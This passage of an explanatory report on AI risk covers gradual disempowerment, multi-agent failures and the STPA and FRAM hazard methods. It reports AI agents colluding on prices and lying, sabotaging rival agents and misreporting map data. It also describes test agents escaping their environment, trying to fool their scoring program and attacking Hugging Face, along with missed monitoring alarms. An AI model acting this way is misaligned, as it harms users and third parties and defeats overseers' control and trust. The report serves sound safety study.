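Practical drift doesn't even require a review. Scott Snook, a scholar of organisations, introduced the term in a 2000 book about the Black Hawk shootdown to describe how local practice slowly departs from written procedure. Each unit adapts the general rules to its own work. This does no harm while the units seldom depend on one another, and nobody corrects it. When they do depend on one another, each unit assumes that the others are following the written rules. The operation in Iraq had gone a long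 time without a major accident, so its staff had little reason to compare practice with the plan.

*Designing System Reforms* summarises Jens Rasmussen's similar idea of "migration", in which work practices keep adapting to outside pressures and cause accidents when the changes erode existing controls. Analysts can use FRAM to look for this kind of erosion in routine work.

These accidents still had triggers. Challenger launched on an unusually cold morning, and the fighters happened to meet the helicopters. The accidents are therefore better evidence that organisations overlook slow change than that slow change alone can cause a disaster. Hindsight also makes drift look more predictive than it is, because investigators trace the departures from procedure that led to an accident and seldom count the many that did not.

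### Accumulative existential risk

An existential risk is a possible outcome that would kill everyone or permanently ruin humanity's prospects. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, contrasts two routes to it. On the decisive route, one extremely capable AI system causes an abrupt catastrophe. The argument for the accumulative route has five steps:

1. Many AI systems each do limited damage, for example by spreading false information, weakening computer security or displacing workers.
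2. The damage spreads through particular links between the economy, politics and the military.
3. Damage from different sources combines and grows.
4. Each round leaves society less able to correct itself.
5. Eventually a modest shock causes a collapse from which society cannot recover.

The last step contains a triggering event, so the hypothesis combines accumulation with a cascade. In Kasirzadeh's scenario for 2040, a cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once. Markets crash, riots break out, and years of disinformation hamper the response. An attack of that size would be a disaster even for a society in good condition, so the scenario does little to support the fifth step, in which the shock is modest.

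Kasirzadeh answers the objection that earlier civilisations collapsed without ending humanity by arguing that the modern world is much more tightly connected, as the COVID-19 pandemic showed. The pandemic is good evidence that disruption spreads quickly, but weaker evidence for permanent collapse, because most economies recovered.

### Gradual disempowerment

In 2025, Jan Kulveit and colleagues described a process that needs no trigger, which they called gradual disempowerment. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

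1. The economy, the state and culture serve people largely because they depend on people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and creators.
2. AI becomes a cheaper or better substitute in almost all these roles.
3. Competition pushes companies and governments to use the substitute, even if many would prefer not to.
4. Institutions that need people less have less reason to serve them.
5. Losses in one area weaken the others. People with less economic power, for instance, have less influence over the laws that could restore it.
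6. Eventually people can no longer regain their influence.

Humanity could be permanently disempowered without any AI system seeking power. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that people might remain numerous and prosperous throughout. It sets two conditions for permanent disempowerment: people have lost meaningful influence, and they have no realistic way to restore it. Having little influence at one moment meets only the first condition.

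### Would institutions adapt?

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson doubts that everyone would lose power. Even if nobody earned wages, some people would own capital that AI systems could invest for them, and governments could tax any income AI systems earned. Davidson expects power to concentrate among a few people instead. His rough guess is that if AI systems reliably do what people want, disempowerment of all humans is a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. For most people, extreme concentration would also be a serious loss of influence.

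In *Gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches*, Kulveit responds to arguments that one institution will protect people when another fails. People who hear that the economy may need them less tend to expect the state to redistribute income. When they hear that the state may also need them less, they count on democratic culture, and when culture is in doubt they return to economic or political remedies. Each answer is reasonable alone, but a declining need for people weakens all three safeguards at once, which engineers would call a common-cause failure.

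The reply depends on the first premise. Pensioners are a partial counterexample, since states support many people who no longer work or fight. But pensioners vote and used to work, so their case doesn't settle how states would treat a population they had never needed.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that both arguments include only feedback that makes matters worse. People resist, as English textile workers did when they broke machines in 1811 and 1812 and Hollywood writers did when they struck for limits on AI in 2023. Countries also differ, so the European Union might absorb job losses better than the United States.

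The objection is a little too strong against Kasirzadeh, who allows for temporary recoveries. It applies better to Kulveit and colleagues, who, in Jedlička's reading, assume that AI-equipped security forces would contain a revolt. But resistance must be strong enough to reverse the trend, and Jedlička concedes that the machine-breakers' direct effect was often short-lived.

### Are the claims testable?

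A prediction of slow decline that gives no date is hard to refute, because every calm year is compatible with it. Kasirzadeh answers a related objection, that the process is too complex to track, by calling for monitoring of critical thresholds. The article does not specify those thresholds.

If the fourth premise of the gradual disempowerment argument is right, governments that come to depend less on their citizens' work should become less responsive to them than similar governments that still depend on it. If governments stayed responsive for many years while this dependence fell sharply, that would count against the argument. Both tests would be difficult because wealth, wars and elections also affect how governments behave.

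### Does slow harm leave time?

Davidson also argues that people can respond to gradual problems as they emerge, when they will know more than they do today and have help from capable AI. This is a good reason not to design detailed remedies too early. But Vaughan observes that the long build-up to both shuttle accidents gave NASA more opportunity to intervene, and NASA did not take it. Experts explained away the early warning signs.

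*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) adds that commanders may not detect small losses of control before they have given up their authority. Kulveit points out that companies and governments will build the future AI that people hope will help them, after weaker AI has already changed those institutions' incentives. The AI may therefore serve the institutions rather than the people. Davidson's point holds best where someone measures the change from the start and people can still undo it.

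### Attempts to measure the change

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for signs of disempowerment in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. A language model rated whether each conversation could distort the user's beliefs, replace the user's moral judgment or take over personal decisions. The most common severe risk was distorted beliefs, found in 0.076 percent of conversations. Moderate or severe risk of any of these kinds appeared in about 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1 percent of those about software.

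To look for a trend, the researchers rated more than 500,000 conversations on which users had given feedback between late 2024 and late 2025, using the same criteria for every month. The share rated as having moderate or severe potential rose, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10 percent. It also rose within the riskiest topics, so a shift towards those topics cannot explain all of the increase.

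However, the users who gave feedback may have changed. If newer models make fewer plain mistakes, users have fewer to report, and troubling conversations make up a larger share of the feedback. Users also rated conversations with disempowering potential more favourably than average, so a company that watched only its ratings could miss the problem.

The study is the most substantial evidence so far, but it covers less than Kulveit and colleagues' argument does. It examines single conversations rather than following the same person over months, and it cannot show whether a government or an economy is becoming less responsive to people. The researchers have ties to both sides of the question, since two work for Anthropic and two helped write the original paper on gradual disempowerment.

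*When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) studies AI assistants that help one person at a bystander's expense. It defines a person's empowerment as how much information their actions carry about what happens next. Suppose an employee sets the office to one of four temperatures. If the room always follows the setting, the employee's empowerment is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. If an assistant working for the manager then replaces half of the employee's choices with a temperature picked at random from the four, the employee's empowerment falls to about 0.45 bits. A measure of which outcomes remain possible would miss this loss, because all four temperatures still occur.

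*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) deals with people who rely on an AI adviser. It defines a person's loss at time t as

loss = what the person could attain at the start − what the actual course of events attains

Because the first term stays fixed, many small losses add up instead of disappearing into a new baseline. The definition is useful, but applying it to real people would require estimating what they could have attained without the advice.

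Estimates of how fast whole institutions lose capacity are mostly assumptions. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) simulates public bodies that lose 8 percent of their capacity a year, plus 9 percent from disuse. It bases these rates on research on outsourcing, memory and skills, some of which reports losses of 10 to 15 percent a month. Even 10 percent a month would compound to 72 percent a year, so the choice of 8 percent involves a lot of judgment. The paper also tries rates from 3 percent, which if steady would halve a capacity in about 23 years, to 15 percent, which would halve it in just over four. The simulation can help compare remedies, but it cannot predict when the harm would occur.

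### What an analyst could record

An analyst can add accumulation to a hazard list by recording a quantity and its history in place of a failure. For the refund agent, the entries might look like this:

| Entry | Example | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed baseline | The first release caught 90 of 100 forged claims | Compare every release with the first as well as the last |
| Cumulative limit | A total loss of 5 percent | Hold back any release that exceeds it |
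| Long-run indicator | Share of the agent's decisions that staff overturn | Investigate a steady trend, even if no single value is alarming |
| Ability to reverse | Staff handle a day's claims without the agent | Repeat every three months and record the backlog |

The last entry covers whether people could still take the work back, which is the second condition for permanent disempowerment. The third entry is ambiguous by itself, because staff may overturn fewer decisions if the agent has improved or if they have stopped checking. The team can find out which by planting known errors and seeing whether staff catch them.

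Fixed baselines also go out of date, because forgers change their methods and developers may tune the agent to a familiar test. The team should keep some test claims secret and add new ones. When it replaces the test, it can run the old and new versions on the same release so that earlier and later results can be compared. Someone outside the team should approve any change to the limit, because the team could give reasons for each change, as NASA's reviewers did each time they accepted more damage.

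People outside an organisation may notice drift that its staff have come to regard as normal. *Sailing Too Close to the Wind?* proposes using patients' accounts to detect it in health care, and the retailer could use customers' complaints similarly. Complaints would not reveal forged claims that succeed, because the customers who made them have no reason to complain.

The premises of gradual disempowerment suggest society-wide indicators such as wages as a share of national income and the share of tax revenue that comes from work. Both can fall for reasons unrelated to AI, but many countries have decades of records for them. Few institutions have comparable records of how many decisions their staff make without AI. A ministry that wants this baseline has to start counting before AI changes how its staff make decisions, because the figure will be hard to reconstruct later.

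## What groups of AI agents do that tests of one agent do not show

Institutions may take decades to change, but problems can develop in a group of AI agents within hours, so researchers can test several agents together and repeat the test. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sorts the possible failures by the agents' goals and by whether people want the agents to cooperate.

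| Failure | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Miscoordination | Agents with the same goal fail to cooperate | Two agents of one courier company send a van each to the same customer |
| Conflict | Agents with different goals fail to cooperate | Two travellers' agents keep cancelling each other's booking of one room |
| Collusion | Agents cooperate where people want them to compete | Two shops' pricing agents agree not to undercut each other |

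Seven risk factors can lead to these failures.

| Risk factor | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Information asymmetries | Some agents have information that others lack | A seller's agent knows the most a buyer will pay |
| Network effects | A small change in the links changes the whole group's behaviour | One more reader per message lets an error spread |
| Selection pressures | Training or competition favours harmful behaviour | Shoppers choose the agents that haggle hardest |
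| Destabilising dynamics | Agents that adapt to one another create feedback loops | Two booksellers' programs push a price into the millions |
| Commitment and trust | Agents cannot make promises that others can rely on | Both sides want a truce, but neither dares to stop first |
| Emergent agency | A group has goals or abilities that no member has | Agents combine partial skills to carry out an attack |
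| Multi-agent security | Groups create new openings for attackers | A criminal splits a harmful task into harmless-looking pieces |

Hammond and colleagues acknowledge that their factors overlap and that the list may be incomplete. They also note that agents that serve their owners faithfully can still conflict if the owners want different things. When they wrote, groups of advanced agents were rare outside controlled settings such as automated warehouses, but there is now much more evidence about such groups.

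### Competition for a shared resource

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes agents that had to get jobs through a system with limited capacity and had no other means of coordinating. They wrote programs that requested a slot 30 times a second. In one run, they sent 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117. A single agent that makes requests too often would probably just waste some computing time. These figures come from one run and may not be typical.

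Anthropic attributes such failures to how similar agents are when they run on the same model with similar instructions. In another experiment, 18 of 30 agents gave their working copy of a program the same name.

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared teams of agents with single agents. In a team, each user had a separate agent, and the agents could message one another. In the alternative, a single agent, the coordinator, served all the users. The study covered 77 scenarios in four settings and up to five models, usually with 20 runs per scenario. Each request was easy enough for one agent, so a difference in results suggests a difference in coordination rather than skill.

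| Shared resource | Opus 5 team | Opus 5 coordinator | Sonnet 5 team | Sonnet 5 coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget (share of the best possible result) | 30% | 64% | 12% | 32% |
| Queue for software changes (share of the best possible result) | 81% | 92% | 78% | 93% |
| Clinic calendar, with facts spread over several calls (urgent patients booked in time and displaced patients rebooked) | 70% | 85% | 45% | 60% |

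In the fourth setting, personal assistants arranged a group meal or trip, and the coordinator honoured one user's special request about twice as often as the teams did.

The teams did worst with the computing budget, which was too small for everyone's jobs. As teams grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that took any action fell from 66 to 10 percent. Apparently no agent took responsibility for ranking the jobs. When Paliskara and colleagues added a lead agent told to rank the jobs by value, Claude teams of four and eight agents outperformed the coordinator.

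GPT and Qwen agents cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, while Opus 5 never did. Runs with this interference usually scored higher than other runs of the same scenario, so a company that tracked only the total value of completed work might mistake the interference for good coordination.

The rules of a queue can also encourage agents to form alliances. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, had agents A, B and C share one processor. Each needed ten hours, but only 20 cheap hours were available. An agent that finished a stage of its work could move one other agent to the front of the queue. A did this for C in four of six runs and never for B, which was already next in line. When the favour was free, A and C tended to use up the cheap hours, and B could not afford to finish. Charging $80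 for it made the alliance temporary. The sample is small, but it suggests that changing the queue's rules can prevent some of the harm without changing the agents.

### Sellers that stop competing

Anthropic also had three to eight agents sell the same product, which each bought wholesale for 10. Each agent's goal was to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When they had no direct channel, they used a public list to match one another's prices to the penny.

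A simple calculation shows why this can pay. Suppose three sellers charge 15 and share one sale per round. Each earns

(15 − 10)/3 ≈ 1.67

per round. A seller that undercuts the others by a cent earns 4.99 once. If the others then cut their prices to 10, nobody earns anything more. Keeping to the high price earns 5.00 over three rounds, so undercutting pays only when fewer than three rounds remain. Each agent serves its owner well, and the buyers bear the cost. As with the two booksellers, a test against a fixed price would mislead, because the agent would probably undercut that price and appear to compete.

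Huang and colleagues found collusion less consistently. Their three sellers had a cost of 10, played ten rounds and could send open messages. A run counted as collusion if prices drifted upwards or stayed at 15 or more. This happened in one of five runs with plain instructions, in none of five when the instructions recommended long-term thinking, and in three of five when they also gave the agents a patient personality. Even if the instructions made no difference, a gap as large as the one between none and three would occur about one time in six. The experiment shows that agents can collude without being told to, but not which instructions encourage it.

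A cartel needs at least two members, but a developer's training can apparently also make a model more or less inclined to join one. Anderson reports that Claude lied, formed illegal cartels and refused to pay refunds in the vending-machine simulation Vending-Bench Arena. Anthropic traced this behaviour to training in business tasks and in resisting hostile agents. It disappeared when the company left that training out for Claude Opus 4.8.

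### Information that stays with one agent

Suppose four agents have to choose between two job candidates. All four know three strengths of candidate A. Candidate B has four strengths, but each agent knows only one, and each knows a different one. Every agent therefore sees three strengths for A and one for B, although the group together knows all four of B's.

Anthropic gave groups of four agents problems of this kind, with 400 runs per model. Groups running Claude Mythos 5 chose the better option about 85 percent of the time, while groups running the other models did so between 17 and 36 percent of the time. The weaker groups did worse than chance because the facts that every agent knew favoured the wrong option. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time, so the groups must have failed to share the decisive facts or to give them enough weight.

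More trust among agents does not always help. In another of Anthropic's experiments, an agent relied on four sources, one of which sometimes lied. As the lies became more frequent, Mythos 5's accuracy stayed near 85 percent, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62 percent. Instructing agents to doubt one another might help here, but it would make it harder for an agent with a decisive fact to persuade its group.

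The four sources followed a script, so this weakness shows up in a test of one agent. The same is probably true of a result from Huang and colleagues, in which one drone agent could see a whole map and told another where to fly. The first agent's main goal was to raise the team's score, and its secondary goal was to raise its own score. Over eight runs, 72 of its 128 reports about the map were false. Only that agent misreported, so a tester could look for this behaviour by pairing it with a scripted partner.

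Sometimes the platform causes the failure. In the group bookings that Paliskara and colleagues studied, other agents had sent the special request to the ordering agent in at least 94 percent of completed runs, but that agent had received it before ordering in only 47 to 67 percent. The researchers then repeated failed runs with a program that blocked the order until the agent had read its messages. With Opus 5, the agents honoured the request in 73 percent of these repeat runs, compared with 46 percent of repeat runs without the program.

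The clinic results are harder to interpret. Three extra instructions, including one not to send urgent patients elsewhere, raised the Opus 5 teams' success from 70.5 to 95.3 percent, well above the coordinator's 84.3 percent. But the coordinator did not receive these instructions and might also have improved with them. Unclear priorities, which can also affect a single agent, may therefore explain part of the teams' original shortfall.

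### Three agents with incompatible tasks

Anthropic based another experiment on behaviour it had seen in real use. Three copies of one model shared a machine, and each was assigned to rewrite the same program in a different programming language. At first, none had any information about the others. Anthropic did 120 four-hour runs per model. Any of the three tasks would have been routine for an agent working alone.

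The agents soon treated one another's changes as deliberate obstruction, whichever model they used. They locked one another out of accounts, repeatedly shut down one another's programs and disguised their own programs. Most runs with the older models Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or remained unsettled. With Mythos 5, 98 percent of runs ended in a truce, often after agents recognised that their instructions were incompatible.

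The 98 percent figure is good evidence that a better model can end such a conflict, but it measures only how runs ended. In some runs with Mythos 5, one agent forced the others out before they made peace. A truce between agents also may not satisfy their users. In several runs, Mythos 5 agents held a contest to see which programming language performed best. In one of these, the agent working in Rust looked for criteria that would seem neutral but favour its own version. The losers then abandoned their users' instructions. In some other runs, agents asked a person to intervene, which their users would probably have preferred.

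### Six agents and twenty researchers

Most of these experiments leave out people, who may also give an agent conflicting instructions. In February 2026, *Agents of Chaos*, by Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, reported on six agents with email accounts, long-term memory and control of their own virtual computers. For two weeks, 20 AI researchers used the agents and tried to break them. The study describes eleven cases of failure, including agents obeying strangers, disclosing private information and passing unsafe practices on to other agents.

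The first case involved only one agent but the interests of two people, the agent's owner and a researcher. The researcher told the agent a secret and later asked it to delete the email containing the secret. The agent had no tool for deleting emails, so it proposed resetting its whole email account. The researcher agreed, and the agent lost access to its mail.

People started most of the agents' actions, and the set-up let several people use the same agent, against the software's security advice. Shapira and colleagues wanted to show that such failures can happen, so they did not estimate how often they happen. Their study is stronger evidence about agents that deal with several people than about groups of agents.

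### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills got out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Each agent was supposed to work alone. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents had met on an improvised message board. These agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files within a week, and about 700 of the agents took part in the attack. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents reached dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained some private data.

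Many of the agents had tasks that were probably impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the board were among those 198. The agents tried to fool the program that scored them, and searched Hugging Face's systems mainly for clues to how that program worked. The attack did not improve their scores. Most already had the answers, and the scoring program did not check how they had found them.

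Wijk and colleagues judge that the group reached technical milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even over a long run. Agents divided the work, and some gave up their own chance of passing to run risky experiments for the others. The group may have been less orderly than the "sprawling hierarchy" described in Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026). The main early coordinator sent only about a tenth of all assignments while it was active, and OpenAI quotes an agent complaining that others had ignored its requests to pause.

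Cooperation does not always add this much. Anthropic had 45 agents work together to search 15 open-source projects for security flaws. They found 266, while agents working separately found 21. But the group used about four times as much computing, and about half of the flaws it found were outside the areas that the separate agents had to search. Within those areas, the two methods were about equally efficient. But only 12 flaws were found by both methods, so a test of separate agents would have missed most of what the group found.

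Messages from other agents also made agents less restrained. One agent noted that it should not harm real systems without authorisation, and paused. Another then posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent continued. Over 90 percent of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack quickly joined in. A few declined, and one vetoed a plan to email an outsider for access. Wijk and colleagues found no agent that tried to alert a person.

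The 90 percent figure probably overstates how easily an ordinary agent would join. Anderson points out that agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat, which would have made them more open to the others' suggestions.

OpenAI identifies four patterns behind the incident: cheating on tasks, persistence when a task seems impossible, unauthorised communication and the adoption of other agents' goals. A test of one agent can reveal the cheating and the persistence, but a tester needs several agents, or at least messages that seem to come from other agents, to reveal the other two. OpenAI believes the unauthorised communication grew out of training in which agents are supposed to work together.

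People also missed warnings. The first message of this kind dates from May, during training. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), a monitoring tool raised an alarm on 27 June. Staff traced it to agents using a message board and let the test continue. In early July, OpenAI rebuilt the affected service after an outage. The rebuild erased the board, but the leaders of the response did not know the board was significant, and agents soon set up another.

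OpenAI had run the test without many of its usual safeguards. It reports that the tendency to attack infrastructure can fall more than a hundredfold under ChatGPT's normal instructions and software, and that its current monitoring would have raised an alarm more than a day before the breach. These findings suggest that safeguards on individual agents can prevent much group misbehaviour, but they come from the company responsible, and Wijk and colleagues did not examine its safeguards. Their investigation was also limited because they spent six days at OpenAI and left most of the reading to AI agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack.

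Another developer's model has behaved similarly. Anderson reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found copies of Mythos 5 using public code repositories to coordinate across separate test runs.

### Properties of groups and weaknesses of models

Replacing all but one of the agents with a script helps sort these results. If the problem persists, it lies at least partly in the remaining agent, and a simpler test can find it. If newer models also have the problem less often, it may be temporary.

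| Result | Could a test of one agent with scripted partners reveal it? | Do stronger models do better? |
|---|---|---|
| Flooded job queue | Only the frequent requests, not the flood | Unknown |
| Agreed minimum prices | Partly, if the script proposes a deal | Unknown; training makes a difference |
| Unshared facts | Partly | Yes: 85% correct, compared with 36% at most |
| Sabotage over incompatible tasks | Partly, if the script undoes the agent's work | Yes, in how conflicts end |
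| Idle agents in large teams | Probably not | Partly: Opus 5 beats Sonnet 5 but trails its own coordinator |
| False reports about the map | Yes | Unknown |
| Joining an attack | Partly, if the script posts a go-ahead | Unknown |

The answers in the second column are inferences from how each experiment worked, not results of scripted tests. For example, an agent might not start sabotaging a script that interferes only once.

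 Sabotage, for example, might not begin against a script that interferes only once.

In Anthropic's largest software project, with 80 agents, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 proposed 876 and 980 changes but completed few of them, while newer models completed most of theirs. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview did so largely because their agents kept to their own files. Of the five models tested, only Sonnet 5 combined a high completion rate with much shared work. A company that looked only at completed changes could not tell whether its agents had learned to cooperate or to avoid one another.

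Anthropic's experiments also exaggerate how similar agents are, because most of them used copies of one model with nearly identical instructions. The company expects more variety in real use, where agents have different histories and developers. That variety would probably make agents less likely to flood a queue or make a bad bet at the same time. But many companies will run large numbers of copies, and about 95 percent of the agents in the Hugging Face attack ran on the same model.

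Anderson cites a 2026 study by Papadopoulos and colleagues that found the spread of bad behaviour between AI agents easy to limit at present, but suspects that realistic spread is hard to simulate. Another study Anderson cites found that organisations of AI agents often behaved less ethically than the same model did alone. Both findings can be true, since a group may behave worse because of how it divides responsibility, even if no bad idea spreads from one agent to the next.

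The strongest evidence that groups have properties of their own is therefore the performance gap between a team and a single agent running the same recent model. Opus 5 teams achieved less than half of what their coordinator achieved with the shared computing budget, and even Mythos 5 groups did worse than one agent that had all the facts. A lead agent closed the gap in the smaller budget teams, but agents with unrelated owners, such as the retailer's agent and the shopping agent, have nobody to appoint a lead.

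## Analysing control and everyday variation with STPA and FRAM

Safety engineers would call a lead agent that ranks other agents' jobs a controller. Analysts use System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to find hazards in the instructions that controllers give and the information they get back, and the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) to find hazards in the ordinary variation of daily work. Neither method requires something to have broken, so analysts might use them to find hazards that have no row in an FMEA.

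### The four steps of STPA

Consider a robotaxi fleet whose cars sometimes wait for a remote assistant to confirm that they may cross a junction.

In the first step, analysts list the losses that the people concerned would not accept, and the hazards that could lead to them. In STPA, a hazard is a system state that leads to a loss under worst-case conditions outside the system. For the fleet, the losses might be an injury and a late ambulance. One hazard (H1) is that a car enters a junction when crossing is unsafe. Another (H2) is that a car stands in a travel lane for more than two minutes. Analysts invert each hazard to get a safety constraint, such as "no car may stand in a travel lane for more than two minutes".

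The second step is to draw the control structure, a diagram of who controls what. Managers set rules and staffing for the assistants, the assistants send confirmations to the cars, and the cars send requests and camera images back to the assistants. Each controller acts on a process model, its own representation of what it controls. *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (Diemert and Weber, 2023) points out that this model may be wrong. For example, an assistant might be looking at an image taken before a fire engine came round the corner.

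In the third step, analysts take each control action and consider four ways in which it could be unsafe.

| Form | The action "confirm that the car may cross" | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | Nobody answers, and the car stays in the lane | H2 |
| Given | An assistant confirms while a fire engine is approaching | H1 |
| Given too early, too late or in the wrong order | The confirmation comes after the car has blocked the lane for five minutes | H2 |
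| Stopped too soon or applied too long | Does not apply to a single answer | None |

The fourth step is to work out loss scenarios, which explain how each unsafe action could come about. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, use four questions devised by Leveson's co-author John Thomas. Applied to the late confirmation, they might produce these answers:

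1. Did the controller act wrongly on correct information? The assistant saw the request but had to consult a supervisor first.
2. Was the information wrong, late or missing? The request waited in a queue behind hundreds of others.
3. Did the right action fail to get through? The mobile network delayed the answer.
4. Did the action arrive without having the expected effect? The car received its answer, but another robotaxi was in the way.

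In the second and fourth scenarios, every car and every assistant is working properly.

### Would an analyst have written the row in advance?

In STPA, analysts must consider whether each control action could come too late, so they could easily have written the row about late confirmations before the San Francisco power cut. Whether that row would have helped depends on the other steps.

There was good reason to list H2 in the first step, because about ten robotaxis had blocked the streets of North Beach in 2023. An analyst who assumed that every stopped car was in a "minimal risk condition" would have left H2 out, and would then have seen a late confirmation as only an inconvenience to the passenger.

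The diagram also affects which causes an analyst finds. If it has one box for the car and one for the assistant, the obvious causes of delay are a distracted assistant and a bad connection. To find the queue, the analyst has to note that one team serves the whole fleet and imagine all the cars requesting help at once. An analyst would therefore probably have written the row but could easily have missed the scenario that occurred. Working through the example today makes the method look better than it is, because we already know about the queue.

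Engineers can then turn the row and the scenario into a numerical requirement. In the illustrative queue, the wait reached 5 minutes. To cut it to one minute, the company would need 28 assistants instead of 20, or software that could drive for 14 minutes between requests instead of 10.

Analysts can also apply the four forms to a remedy, such as Waymo's new option to mark a region as blacked out. The mark lasts for some time, so the fourth form applies. If staff remove the mark while many signals are still dark, requests may surge again. If they leave it in place after the power returns, the cars will act on outdated information.

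Diemert and Weber extend STPA to systems that change their own behaviour while running. In their scheme, the mark would probably count as a change that is safe only under certain conditions, which the system must check before each use. They have a separate category for changes whose options nobody can list or prove safe in advance. A language model that keeps learning in use would probably fall into that category.

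### How FRAM works

The safety researcher Erik Hollnagel set out FRAM in a 2012 book. Analysts using FRAM describe work as a set of activities, called functions, and give each function up to six aspects. The table describes the review of a code change written by an AI agent.

| Aspect | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Input | What starts the function or what it transforms | The proposed change |
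| Output | The result | An approved or rejected change |
| Precondition | What must be true before it starts | The automatic tests have passed |
| Resource | What it uses | The reviewer's time |
| Control | What regulates it | The company's review rules |
| Time | Limits on timing | A release due on Friday |

Two functions are coupled when the output of one is an input, control or other aspect of another. Analysts then consider how each function varies on ordinary days and what happens when several variations coincide. Hollnagel borrowed the word "resonance" from physics, where small vibrations can add up to a large one.

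Suppose a monitoring program also examines the agent's work and sends the reviewer an alert if it finds a problem. Reviews normally take between 20 minutes and two hours, and alerts arrive after 10 to 40 minutes. When a quick review coincides with a slow alert, the faulty code goes in before the alert arrives. If all times within these ranges are equally likely and the two times are independent, this happens to about one in 15 of the changes that trigger an alert.

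On a busy day, reviewers hurry and alerts queue. If both now take 20 to 40 minutes, the alert arrives too late half the time. No review was faster and no alert slower than on other days, so an analyst looking for deviations might find nothing to record. (FRAM does not produce such probabilities; they come from the invented times.)

### Medical devices and image generators

Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) analysed three systems in *From Silos to Systems*, an early application of STPA to AI. A Dutch program warns doctors of sepsis in premature babies, a Canadian one adjusts insulin doses for people with diabetes, and a group of image generators helps artists draw storyboards. They drew three control diagrams for each system, covering its development and use.

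The four steps worked, but the researchers adapted them for AI and called the result PHASE. They counted losses of privacy and creative diversity as well as injuries. They also allowed a component to change roles. The sepsis program, for example, is an adviser when doctors are free to ignore it, but becomes a controller if the hospital requires them to use it. They also added a class of loss scenario in which retraining, updates or wider use outpace the safeguards. Waymo's confirmation rule would fit this class, because the company introduced the rule early in its deployment.

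An accuracy audit tests only the model, so the sepsis program might pass one and still contribute to a death because a doctor trusts it too much or misreads its alarm. Across the three cases, the researchers often found that teams had no way to pass information back to one another. For example, a model's developers might have no contact with the people who had collected its data.

One researcher did the analyses and the other two reviewed them. Nobody analysed the same systems with FMEA, so the study shows that STPA can be used for AI, but not that it reveals more than other methods.

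*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* examines an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and has access to secret code. It lists 18 hazards and follows one, the agent sending secrets out of the company. In one scenario, staff notice an attempt but use a working shutdown control too late, because managers want an urgent project finished and the security team lacks the authority to overrule them. The scenario is invented, but late intervention is a realistic concern, since OpenAI's staff let their test continue after an alarm weeks before the attack on Hugging Face.

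### A coding agent inside an AI company

In a June 2026 study, Carlucci and colleagues combined three methods to examine a hypothetical but typical AI company in which an agent writes and runs code under human supervision. They drew the company's safeguards from current laws and from the published policies and reports of several AI developers.

One of the three was System-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA), a relative of STPA that engineers use when they have only a general description of a planned system. Analysts check whether each control action has someone to carry it out, a process to act on and a channel for feedback. The study's table of the company's controls has 21 rows, in which the researchers found about 50 gaps and inconsistencies. Four control actions had no named executor:

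- keeping the policy on what the AI model may access up to date
- assessing catastrophic risks from internal use and writing quarterly summaries of them
- pausing or restricting the model if confidence in it drops
- reporting safety incidents to the regulator

Companies may have assigned this work without publishing the names, so Carlucci and colleagues do not claim that nobody does it. The gaps still matter to outsiders because California law requires the quarterly summaries and incident reports, and a regulator needs to know who is responsible for them.

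Another finding is less secure. The researchers write that the published documents name someone who can expand a model's use but nobody who can reduce it. Yet their own table includes a safety officer who can "authorise or restrict" the scope of deployment. The documents seem to lack a named person who can pause a model already in use, which is the third item in the list.

The STPA reduced the company to three controllers: the safety team, a software engineer and the agent. It identified 22 unsafe variants of their seven control actions. In one, the safety team stops the agent only after it has produced harmful output. An approval procedure or a signal stuck in a queue could cause the delay. Even a quick stop may come too late if automated systems have already picked up the faulty code.

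The FRAM analysis deals with safeguards that work at first and then erode. It describes four patterns:

- **Drift in the same direction.** One policy function sets the rules for developers, the agent, reviewers and monitors. Under pressure to work faster, staff grant more exceptions and remove alerts that seldom find anything. All the safeguards weaken together.
- **A new model.** The company upgrades the agent overnight, but the monitoring still reflects the old model's behaviour.
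- **A codebase full of the agent's work.** The agent reads existing code before writing more. Over months, its own habits become part of the tests and examples that people use to judge it.
- **Persuasive explanations.** The reviewer reads the agent's explanation before or alongside the code, and tends to confirm it instead of judging the code independently.

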